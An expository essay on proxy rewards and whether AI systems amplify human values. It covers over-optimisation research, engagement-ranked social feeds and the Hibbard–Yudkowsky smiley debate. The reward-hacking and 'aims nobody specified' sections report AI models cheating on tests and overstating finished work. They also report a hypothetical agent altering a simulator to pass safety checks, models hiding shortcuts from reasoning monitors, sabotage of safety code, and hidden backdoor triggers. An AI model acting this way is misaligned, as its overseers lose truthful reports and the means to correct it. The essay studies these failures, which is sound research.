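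Wang and Huang's second result is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI systems reliably amplify human values. Each tool that developers give an agent adds at least one quality to check, and pairs of tools add more, because the agent can combine them badly. If every pair matters, ten tools add at least 55 qualities and a hundred add at least 5,050. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities that gets measured shrinks towards zero. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that sufficiently capable agents would start trying to make their own work harder to evaluate.

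### Proxies that include everything

If a proxy fails because it omits some attributes, a natural remedy is to include them all. Neth points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't cover proxies that depend on every attribute. Such a proxy can still be simpler than true utility, for instance if its designer adds up two attributes without knowing how much weight each deserves.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) took up this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They proved that for any state in which no attribute can be improved without giving up some of another, some proxy that rises with every attribute would lead a powerful enough optimiser there. All of the school's ten-hour timetables are states of this kind. If the school maximises 2a + b, it counts every hour of both activities, but an hour of practice always scores more, so it again ends with ten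 hours of practice and nothing else. In the paper's own example, an agent running a restaurant has learned to care about both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. With the wrong exchange rate between them, it serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction completely.

They also asked how accurate a proxy must be overall. Suppose an agent controls two railway switches. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision. A proxy that copies the first three ratings but gives the collision 1.0 is right about three of the four settings, yet an agent that maximises it will always crash the trains. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and a proxy that is wrong about just one of them can be equally disastrous. Random testing would almost certainly miss the error, but an optimiser that compares all the settings would find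 it.

These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say they do not show how often training would produce one. They call one of their constructed proxies unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Their results do show that a proxy can agree with people almost everywhere and still be unsafe to maximise.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimated how much information about people's wishes a safe reward would need. They studied rewards that depend only on outcomes and not on how the system brings them about. Such rewards are attractive because developers can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. The paper counts performance as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold that a system acting at random could meet. An untrained robot, after all, just falls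 over and lies there. The lower limit they proved is

bits of information ≥ D / p

where p is the best chance a capable system has of bringing about any one particular outcome, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If one outcome in a hundred is safe and people want at least even odds of a safe result, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the reward has to carry at least 2.3 million bits, which is no more than a small picture file. If only one outcome in 2^1000 is safe, the figure is about 500 million. Marklund and colleagues think that real cases are far worse. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest terabytes for each outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes.

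The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, but human values are much more regular. Someone who learns that it is bad to flood a village doesn't need a separate lesson for the next village. Marklund and colleagues extended the proof to groups of similar outcomes, but still treated the groups as unrelated. Pretraining text also contains a great deal of information about what people care about, which a reward model can draw on. The theorem therefore shows that the amplifier claim depends on models generalising human values well to outcomes nobody has described to them.

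In this model, catastrophe happens because the system is competent. The paper also proves that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy containing that amount improves on the starting point if the optimisation pressure is low enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law, and it corresponds to the first four extra hours of practice in the school example.

### Experiments on learned rewards

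Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the rise and fall in language models in 2022. Collecting human ratings for every answer would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It compared pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models learned from its choices. The researchers then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score went on rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed the curve

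gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are numbers fitted to the data. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to zero when d is 5.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises research in which larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores, while the size of the model under training made little difference. It also cites an earlier finding that when developers had specified the reward badly, more capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than weaker ones. In another experiment it lists, however, a model with 6.9 billion weights over-optimised less than one with a billion. Greater size alone therefore doesn't predict a worse result. Much depends on how good the reward is and how far training optimises for it.

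Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of human data to the picture. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they proved that the average gain in true quality can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. If σ is 1 and pM is 1,000, the data allow a gain of at most 3.9. A thousand times as many comparisons raise that to only 5.4. Pressure beyond what the data support can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, a curve of this form explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

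A more accurate judge can be worse to train on. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge short stories, then used these judges to train other models to write them. A larger model, trained on Reddit votes, served as the reference. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the reference more often than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained by the judge that answered at once reached a higher peak. One writer trained by a reasoning judge rose to 803 points on the reference's rating scale, then fell to 501. On the usual version of this scale, that gap means the reference would pick the earlier version's stories about 85% of the time.

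The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The reference is an imperfect proxy too, since it agreed with the Reddit votes on only 79% of new pairs. But the experiment shows that a judge can pass a test on existing stories and still mislead a writer that changes in response to it. Developers who check a reward model only on a fixed set of answers would miss this failure.

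Developers usually limit optimisation pressure by penalising a model for moving far from its starting point, stopping training early, or combining several reward models and trusting the more pessimistic scores. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as *quantilisers*, which choose at random from the best-scoring few per cent of options. A quantiliser that draws from the top 1% can make a given disaster at most 100 times as likely as a random choice from all the options would, however wrong the proxy's score for it is.

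Another remedy is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that people can reach the best possible state this way, provided that the system leaves the attributes the proxy omits alone between revisions. Neth replies that people would need to measure every attribute and how much each currently matters, and that they use proxies because they can't. Neth prefers to stop the system whenever things seem to be getting worse, which requires people to notice in time and the system to let them switch it off. All these methods can work, but they involve restraining or correcting the system, which would be unnecessary if it stayed in line with human values by itself as it became more powerful.

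### Errors that raters share

Training a reward model on more human ratings averages out raters' random errors but makes the model learn their shared errors more reliably. Suppose raters score answers for quality, and each score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 100 raters' scores is then off by only about 0.1. If instead every rater adds half a point when an answer sounds confident, the average score for confident answers is half a point too high, whether there are 100 raters or a million.

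A model can also learn to exploit the shared error, because that error follows a pattern, unlike a rater's random slips. For example, the model can learn to sound confident, which may be much easier than being right. Aouad and colleagues found that random mistakes in the comparisons left the form of their law unchanged. Wang and Huang attribute sycophancy to a shared error in which raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, so the reward gives too much weight to pleasing people.

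The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly maximised the rewards human raters assign would kill those raters. In the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant asks why a slightly wrong reward would be so dangerous. The other answers that slight errors would be fine if they were slight everywhere, but that human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations, and a powerful system could bring those situations about. For example, it might take control of the device that records the ratings to get higher ones.

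The first participant objects that training would punish such behaviour, and that a huge number of varied examples might specify every important aspect of a happy life. The reply is that a system could learn both what happiness is and what earns a high rating, and training would favour what earns a high rating wherever the two differ. This reply assumes that the system ends up pursuing the ratings themselves, which training on ratings doesn't guarantee. The weaker claim that strong optimisation makes shared errors matter more doesn't depend on this assumption.

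Even a rater who makes no mistakes can give misleading evidence, because people often choose things as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small example, retold here with a holiday. An ordinary day is worth 0 to a traveller, a day at the airport −1 and a day on holiday 100. The traveller always goes to the airport when a trip is possible, but on average 100 ordinary days pass between trips. The average value of a day is therefore about 0.97.

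An assistant that learns from the traveller's choices might conclude that airport days are good in themselves and give them 5 points. Going on to the holiday then earns an average of about 1.03 points a day, because many ordinary days follow it, while staying at the airport earns 5. The assistant therefore keeps the traveller at the airport permanently, which is the worst possible outcome. Marklund and colleagues proved that in such a case even slightly confusing means with ends leads to the worst result, if the goal is valuable and rare enough. Real environments are less extreme, but the example shows that a reward learned entirely from a person's sincere choices can still lead an assistant to do the opposite of what that person wants.

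### Reward hacking in current systems

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Wang and colleagues describe cases that include padding answers because raters tend to prefer longer ones, flattering an AI judge, and rewriting the tests a program is supposed to pass. Wiener's machine that wins its war games but loses the country would be an extreme case.

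The problem persists in recent agents. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current systems often oversell their work, play down problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. The post draws on personal experience and doesn't measure how often this happens. But the pattern fits the theory well, because long and difficult work is the hardest for people to check, and a good report is easier to produce than a good result.

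Attempts to train the behaviour away can meet the same difficulty. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had used mentions of shortcuts as a proxy for shortcuts, and training reduced the mentions. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model for revealing in its reasoning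 that it meant to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and went on cheating.

Most known cases of reward hacking did little harm, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, and developers can usually correct a reward once they find the fault. The harm could be greater when the system controls something more important. In one of their hypothetical examples, a company rewards an agent for reducing power cuts on an electricity grid. Most of the cuts come from safety equipment that shuts lines down when readings get too high, so the agent raises the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its changes pass the safety tests. The changes reduce the number of small power cuts but create a serious risk of a very large one.

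### Aims that nobody specified

Even with a perfect reward, a system could learn to pursue something else. Training strengthens whatever produces high scores in the training situations, and several different aims may score equally well there. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it afterwards, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end, still avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before, although the reward had been correct throughout.

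Language models can generalise bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. When asked questions unrelated to code, the trained model sometimes gave harmful advice or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers like these about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was the same in both cases, so the model must have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant.

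Reward hacking can lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests and then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to reason deceptively about its goals, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. The training had not rewarded either behaviour. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour didn't appear.

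The experimenters made these results likely by choosing bad examples or teaching the cheats in advance, so the figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong. The results still count against the amplifier claim, which requires a system's aims to come from what people wanted. In both experiments, narrow training changed the model's behaviour in situations the training did not cover, in a direction its trainers had not chosen.

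Wang and colleagues cite evidence that some misbehaviour learned this way survives later safety training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* describes research in which experimenters trained models to show a behaviour only after a particular trigger. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models, and training against it sometimes taught a model to hide the trigger instead.

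## Human emotional reactions as the thing being maximised

Some systems get their reward directly from people's feelings and impulses. A social media feed learns from what makes its users click, reply or keep watching, and an early proposal for safe superintelligence would have rewarded a machine whenever people looked happy. If human input were enough to keep a system in line with human values, these systems should be among the safest, because they earn no reward until a person reacts, whereas a system that learns from a proof checker can earn reward without any human reaction.

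### How feeds rank posts

Social media companies use the word *engagement* for what users do with a post, such as liking it, sharing it, replying or lingering over it. In April 2023 the ranking algorithm of Twitter, now called X, predicted how likely a user was to engage with a post in each of ten ways, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Ranking algorithms commonly multiply each prediction by a weight and add up the results:

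score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

The company chooses the weights. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday picture and a 0.2% chance of replying to it, but a 2% chance of liking an insulting political post and a 1% chance of replying to that. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the picture scores 0.15 and the political post scores 0.29. The political post therefore appears higher in the feed, although the user is five times as likely to like the picture.

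Changing the measure can fix one fault and leave another. In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos by how long people watched them instead of how often people clicked on them, because ranking by clicks had encouraged misleading titles. Habib and Nithyanand (2025) argue in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions* that watch time is a flawed proxy too. They ran automated accounts that picked videos with a particular emotional tone. When an account picked angry or aggrieved videos, YouTube recommended more of them, and the tendency grew over time.

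Recommendations that ignored an account's history often matched the tone even more closely than personalised ones did. YouTube bases the unpersonalised recommendations on the current video and on what earlier viewers did, so part of the effect came from other viewers' reactions. However, a bot that always picks anger is more consistent than most people, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary viewers get such recommendations.

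### What X amplified and what its users valued

Epstein and colleagues compared the posts X promoted with what 715 American users said they cared about. In September and October 2024, these users installed a browser extension that collected their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm fills. The users also answered a survey about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed.

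The researchers took the posts from followed accounts and worked out which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. They compared the result with each user's own ranking of the 19 values using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Average correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
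|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Across all users, the correlation for amplification was a weak −0.15. In a second study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. X's algorithm started from posts that fitted people's values fairly well and, at least for Democrats, gave more prominence to those that fitted worse, so it was not showing everyone the opposite of what they valued. Users underestimated this effect, and on average both groups thought the algorithm slightly favoured their own values.

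Replies may explain the gap between the parties. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they often reply to argue. If a Democrat argues with posts about obeying rules, the algorithm can learn to show that person more of them, which leads to more arguments. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test. Their data included only 961 likes, reposts and replies to posts with value labels, from 149 people, and replies were 6.8% of all engagement. X's algorithm also gave its largest boost to posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, which could produce a gap even if nobody argued.

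*Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an announcement from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's figures don't support such a general claim, because likes and reposts matched people's values well and only Democrats' replies went against them. By weighting replies so heavily, X gave the most influence to the type of reaction that matched people's values least. A company that gave reposts the most weight would be learning from the same people, and might build a feed closer to their values.

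Milli and colleagues asked people about particular posts instead of general values. In February 2023 they showed 806 Twitter users the first ten posts from their feed, as ranked by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm, mixed with the ten latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm's choices expressed more anger than the latest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. When asked whether they wanted to see posts like each one, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the latest posts overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political choices lower, by 0.18.

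### The argument from revealed preferences

Platforms can reply that behaviour shows what people want better than any survey does. Economists have often trusted *revealed preferences* over stated ones, because people don't always do what they say they will and may answer a questionnaire with whatever sounds best. Early recommendation systems asked people to select topics. Habib and Nithyanand explain that modern ones infer tastes from behaviour, partly because many users find it hard to describe their own. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed.

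Behaviour can reveal things that people's stated values don't. Someone who claims to value calm discussion but argues online every night may not know themselves well. But time on the site can't show that people want what they see there, because a person stuck in a quarrel also spends time on it. Following an account and reposting a message are behaviour too, and in Epstein and colleagues' data both fitted people's stated values. Behaviour therefore reveals several conflicting preferences, and the platform still has to decide which to serve.

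A feed may also change the people whose reactions it learns from. In an experiment that Gauthier and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, summarised by Nature Asia, X users who received the algorithmic feed engaged more, adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had little effect on their views or on whom they followed. If these findings hold, the accounts a person follows partly reflect what the algorithm once showed them. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on hostility between political camps, so the influence may vary between platforms or kinds of opinion.

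### Feeds ranked by chosen values

An alternative is to ask people what they value and rank posts accordingly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) gave X users a slider for each of Schwartz's 19 values. A setting of 1 promoted posts that expressed the value, and −1 demoted them. A language model scored how strongly each post expressed each value, and the system multiplied each score by the matching slider setting and added up the results to rank the post. Most people's settings roughly followed the values they had reported in a questionnaire.

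For the 47 people who could use all the sliders, the researchers compared the new order of posts with X's own. On average, the two rankings put about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order and 47% in opposite orders, a Kendall's tau of 0.06. Chance alone would give about 50% agreement. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues concluded that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see.

That conclusion goes a little further than the result. Two rankings can be unrelated without being in conflict, like rankings of the same books by length and by quality. All the posts came from "For You" feeds, so X had selected them for engagement before the sliders had any effect. The experiments tested whether people could recognise a feed that followed their values, not whether they would rather use it. They picked the right feed out of two in 73% of trials with one slider changed, and in about 62%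 with several changed. Nobody used the feeds for longer than a single session.

A list of 19 values may also be too coarse. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension with 78 values from several sources, including some specific to social media, such as humour. Participants could describe the feed they wanted more precisely with all 78 values than with those from a single source.

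Epstein told Stanford HAI that ranking by stated values is not a cure-all and could produce feeds that mostly echo personal taste. Milli and colleagues found some evidence for this worry. They re-sorted each user's roughly 20 posts by how much the user wanted to see posts like them. The top ten contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's choices. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. With so few posts to choose from, the re-sorting was unlikely to find polite posts from the other side, which some users might have welcomed.

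When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not favour the reader's own side more. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can mute a value compared with the rest of the population, or promoting posts that appeal to people with opposing values. Both ideas restrict what users ask for, but they may serve users' values better than a feed that, like a sycophantic chatbot, follows stated preferences too closely. For example, someone who thinks people should listen to their opponents can also enjoy watching those opponents lose an argument.

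### Hibbard's machines and the tiny smiling faces

X's algorithm can only choose among existing posts, but the theoretical debate is about a system that could change the world to get the reactions it is rewarded for. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed such a system in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He thought fixed laws for robots would fail because laws are always ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligent machine could look for loopholes as a lawyer would. He wanted to give machines the emotion of "unconditional love for all humans" instead.

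Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recognition permanently into more intelligent machines as the basis for their reward, which would be positive when people were happy and negative when people were unhappy. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness so that they could work towards it.

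Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, so he wanted it to care about each person, as a mother cares about each of her children. He also thought that machines made to want human company might force themselves on people, so he wanted them to be rewarded when people wanted to be with them. He insisted that machines should have no interests of their own, so every part of their reward would come from human well-being.

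Eliezer Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example of failure in a book chapter on AI risk, which he circulated in draft in 2006. In a passage that *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes, he asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley in the same class. He thought that if it did, and a superintelligence took its reward from that network, the galaxy might end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

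A maximiser would make the pictures instead of cheering people up because a tiny amount of matter is enough for so many of them. Suppose each picture takes a million atoms. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, enough for 5 × 10¹⁶ pictures, or roughly six million for every person alive. If the reward counted each picture as a smile, people's own smiles would add almost nothing to the total.

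In an email to several discussion lists on 5 June 2006, Hibbard (2006) replied that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor version of the idea. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser that read faces better than any human and would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smileys. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario a contradiction because it required a machine that could control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley from a face.

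Hibbard had also changed his design by then. In a 2004 version, the machine would keep learning to recognise happiness, guided by whether people agreed with its judgements, instead of relying on a recogniser fixed in advance. He thought this would be safer in a world that intelligent machines were changing.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered the next day that intelligence would not correct the error. He wrote that a programmer does not give the machine code to inspect and send back if it is wrong, because "The AI *is* the code". A machine that maximises what its recogniser accepts uses its intelligence to find more things the recogniser will accept. Its choices look stupid only to someone who knows what the programmers wanted. He added that the machine could not make molecular smileys early on, so nobody could teach it then that they don't count. By the time it could make them, the smileys would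 far outnumber people's frowns.

### Telling things apart and classifying them

Hibbard and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their tone suggests. In their last exchange, reproduced in Hibbard's email of 15 June 2006, Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley from a human smile. Even a simple program can tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels. He asked whether the machine would count the smiley as one of the things it was trying to produce.

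He developed this point in *Magical Categories* (2008), beginning with a story he had never managed to trace to a source. The US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. The network correctly classifies 100 new photographs but then fails in the Army's own tests. All the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days, and the network has learned to recognise clouds. The new photographs did not expose this mistake because their tank pictures were also taken on cloudy days.

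The examples fitted both "tank" and "cloudy day", and this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable. There are 8 possible images of three black-or-white pixels, and 2⁸, or 256, ways to sort them into two classes. After a teacher labels four of the images, 16 ways of sorting still fit the labels. For black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side, the number of ways to sort is 2 to the power of 2^65,536. No set of examples can rule out all the wrong ways of sorting, so the result also depends on how the learner generalises.

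Yudkowsky argued that people don't notice this ambiguity because they resolve it using their own purposes. Hibbard found it obvious that a molecular smiley was not a smile because he knew what he wanted the machine to do. Someone sorting works of art might find it just as obvious that the painted Mona Lisa is smiling. New technology can also create cases that older examples don't cover. A machine could not learn whether to switch off a patient's life support from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, because nobody then faced that decision.

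Hibbard replied in 2006 that people already agree on most classifications and rely on this agreement to understand each other. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could learn the same classifications if it were rewarded for agreeing with people. Some cases would be borderline, he said, but a molecular smiley face is clearly not a human being.

On this point, later progress in AI has mostly supported Hibbard. Neural networks generalise much more like people do than the number of possible classifications might suggest, and a current chatbot can explain why a smiley isn't a happy person. Yudkowsky also mocked the idea of making a chess program by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. AlphaZero later learned chess by training a neural network on its own games and their results, though it also searched ahead through possible moves.

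*Magical Categories* also makes an argument that holds even if the machine's idea of a smile matches Hibbard's exactly. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves well. Once it is powerful enough, it can get them more easily by fixing people's faces in a permanent smile and making more such faces. Yudkowsky thought the 2004 design would fail in a similar way, because the machine could mass-produce whatever it counted as people agreeing with it.

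An accurate recogniser does not prevent this, because it correctly classifies the faces as smiling. The fault is in using smiles to stand for happiness. Hibbard's reply would work better for a machine that recognised happiness itself, and by 2006 he was writing about long-term life satisfaction. He also listed safeguards, such as counting a dead person as maximally unhappy and giving unhappiness more weight than happiness. The first would remove the incentive to kill unhappy people, but not the incentive to alter them.

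Hibbard later recognised this problem. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem. He never accepted the argument about smiley faces, and considered it moot now that he had admitted the true error. But the error he admitted is more serious for the amplifier claim, because it doesn't depend on the machine confusing pictures with people. Even if the machine measured satisfaction perfectly and everyone was really satisfied, the result could be a world that people today would be horrified to bring about.

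### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

The success of modern image models reopened the question. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace looked for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. One step in that argument is that human values are so intricate that a machine that learned them slightly wrong would produce something worthless. Grace compared values to faces, which are also intricate, and people notice at once when a face is slightly wrong. Yet models that learn from photographs generate convincing faces, without leaving out noses or anything else that matters, so perhaps models can also learn values.

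Critics replied that generating a face is a different task from finding the image that scores highest as a face. Like a base language model, a generator reproduces the proportions in its training examples. A scorer gives a number to any image, so finding the highest score means searching through all possible images, including kinds absent from its training data.

Suppose that mouths in a collection of portraits are on average 45% as wide as the face, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that people rate wider mouths as better smiles. A scorer learns to add one point for each percentage point of width, which fits the portraits perfectly. A generator trained on the same portraits will nearly always draw a mouth between 35% and 55% as wide as the face. Although both models learned correctly from the portraits, a search for the highest score will choose a mouth as wide as the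 whole face.

Real experiments show a similar contrast. Setting a face generator's random input to its most likely value produces a normal face. When researchers instead changed an image step by step to raise a classifier's score, they often got distorted, dreamlike pictures. Grace's defenders answered that nobody makes good pictures that way. Image models combine a generator with a scorer, so the output has to be both likely and high-scoring. A system could make plans like this too, by producing plans typical of good ones.

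If the combination weights scores as RLHF does, with β as the strength of the pressure, the average mouth width in the example becomes (45 + 25β)%. This is 50%, an ordinary broad smile, when β is 0.2, and 70%, wider than any mouth in the portraits, when β is 1. The generator therefore keeps the result realistic only while β is low, and someone can raise β.

Critics also object that this method gives up quality for familiarity. Little quality is lost with faces, because the examples include many good ones. The loss could be much greater when people want something new, such as the first cure for a disease. Developers would then have to let the system move further from its examples, where the scorer is less reliable. One critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would struggle to produce a normal face, however well a face scorer guided it.

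Another defence is that having a value doesn't require maximising a detector for it. A man who loves his wife notices that she is tired and makes dinner, rather than searching for whatever sight would make him feel most strongly that he is a good husband. If trained systems hold values in this way, their scorers may not need to withstand an extreme search. This seems a fair description of many people, but it is a hypothesis about how AI systems will turn out. It also doesn't apply when a developer trains a system hard on a score, because the training is itself a search for high scores, whatever the system is like.

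The two sides are partly answering different questions. The image models show that a machine can learn a complex human concept from examples without missing anything essential, which many people doubted in 2008. This makes it more likely that developers can give a system a good idea of human values while it is still weak enough to correct. The critics have shown that a model can recognise typical cases well and still give its highest score to a bad one. Neither result shows how hard future systems will search for high-scoring cases.

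People's reactions usually track what they value because of the situations in which people react. For most of history, the easiest way to make someone smile was to do something they liked, and an angry reply usually went to a person who was there to hear it. A feed that selects from millions of posts can already find the ones that provoke replies without offering anything the reader cares about. A system that wrote its own posts could search for the exact sentence that a particular reader could not ignore, and Hibbard's machine could search for ways to change the reader. Each system's reward would depend entirely on human reactions, and each would have an incentive to search further outside the situations in which those reactions were a good guide to people's values.

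## Search guided by something other than human judgement

An AI system can drift away from what people value even when it learns from their reactions. Learning from something else might make it drift further, or might lead it to discover things that people would be glad to know. The outcome depends on which part of its work goes beyond human judgement.

Suppose a program draws thousands of shapes for a better aircraft wing, and a company's engineers pick the most promising. The *options* include shapes no engineer has drawn, but the engineers still choose which ones survive. If the company instead scores each shape by its drag in a wind tunnel, the *signal* also comes from outside human opinion, and a shape that every engineer dislikes can win. People still supply the *standard*, the judgement that low drag is worth pursuing. The standard would come from something other than people only if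 the program pursued an end that nobody had given it, such as sparing birds.

A search that tries new options and scores them by something other than human judgement can find things nobody knew, as when a wind tunnel reveals a good new wing shape. Such a search can refute the claim that AI systems express only what people know, but not the claim that they express only what people want. A wing too thin to hold any fuel might test best in the tunnel, but it would still be a mistake by the company's own standard.

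### AlphaZero

Arthur Samuel's checkers program scored positions by features that Samuel had chosen. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018), by David Silver and colleagues, describes AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind. AlphaZero started with the rules of each game and a neural network with random weights, but no human games and no guidance about what makes a good position.

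For any position, the network gives a probability p for each legal move and a number v, between −1 and 1, that predicts the result. The program learns as follows:

1. It looks ahead from the current position, mostly along moves the network rates highly, and uses v to judge the positions it reaches.
2. It counts how often the search explored each move, and turns the counts into improved probabilities, π.
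3. It chooses a move according to π, and plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, along with a small term that discourages large weights.

The first part of the formula brings the predicted result closer to the actual one. The rest brings the network's first guesses closer to the moves that a search rated best. The improved network then makes the next search better. The program learns from options it generates itself, using a signal that comes from the rules of the game.

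AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program. It often gave up pieces for a lasting initiative and pushed its rook's pawn far up the board, and strong human players took up both ideas. Silver and colleagues had earlier compared two Go networks, one trained on its own games and the other on the games of human experts, in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). The network trained on human games was better at predicting experts' moves, but the one trained on its own games played better.

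However, AlphaZero's standard for success came entirely from people. They invented the games and decided what counts as winning. Training rewarded only the result, so a win always counted for more than a draw, no matter how beautiful the play was.

### The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

Training with checkable rewards brings this approach to language models. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), each of the model's attempts at a problem gets a score of

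(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, they all score 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model starts from human text, so a defender of the reflection claim can argue that this training only brings out abilities the model had already learned from people. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so an ability the model rarely shows will probably appear given enough attempts.

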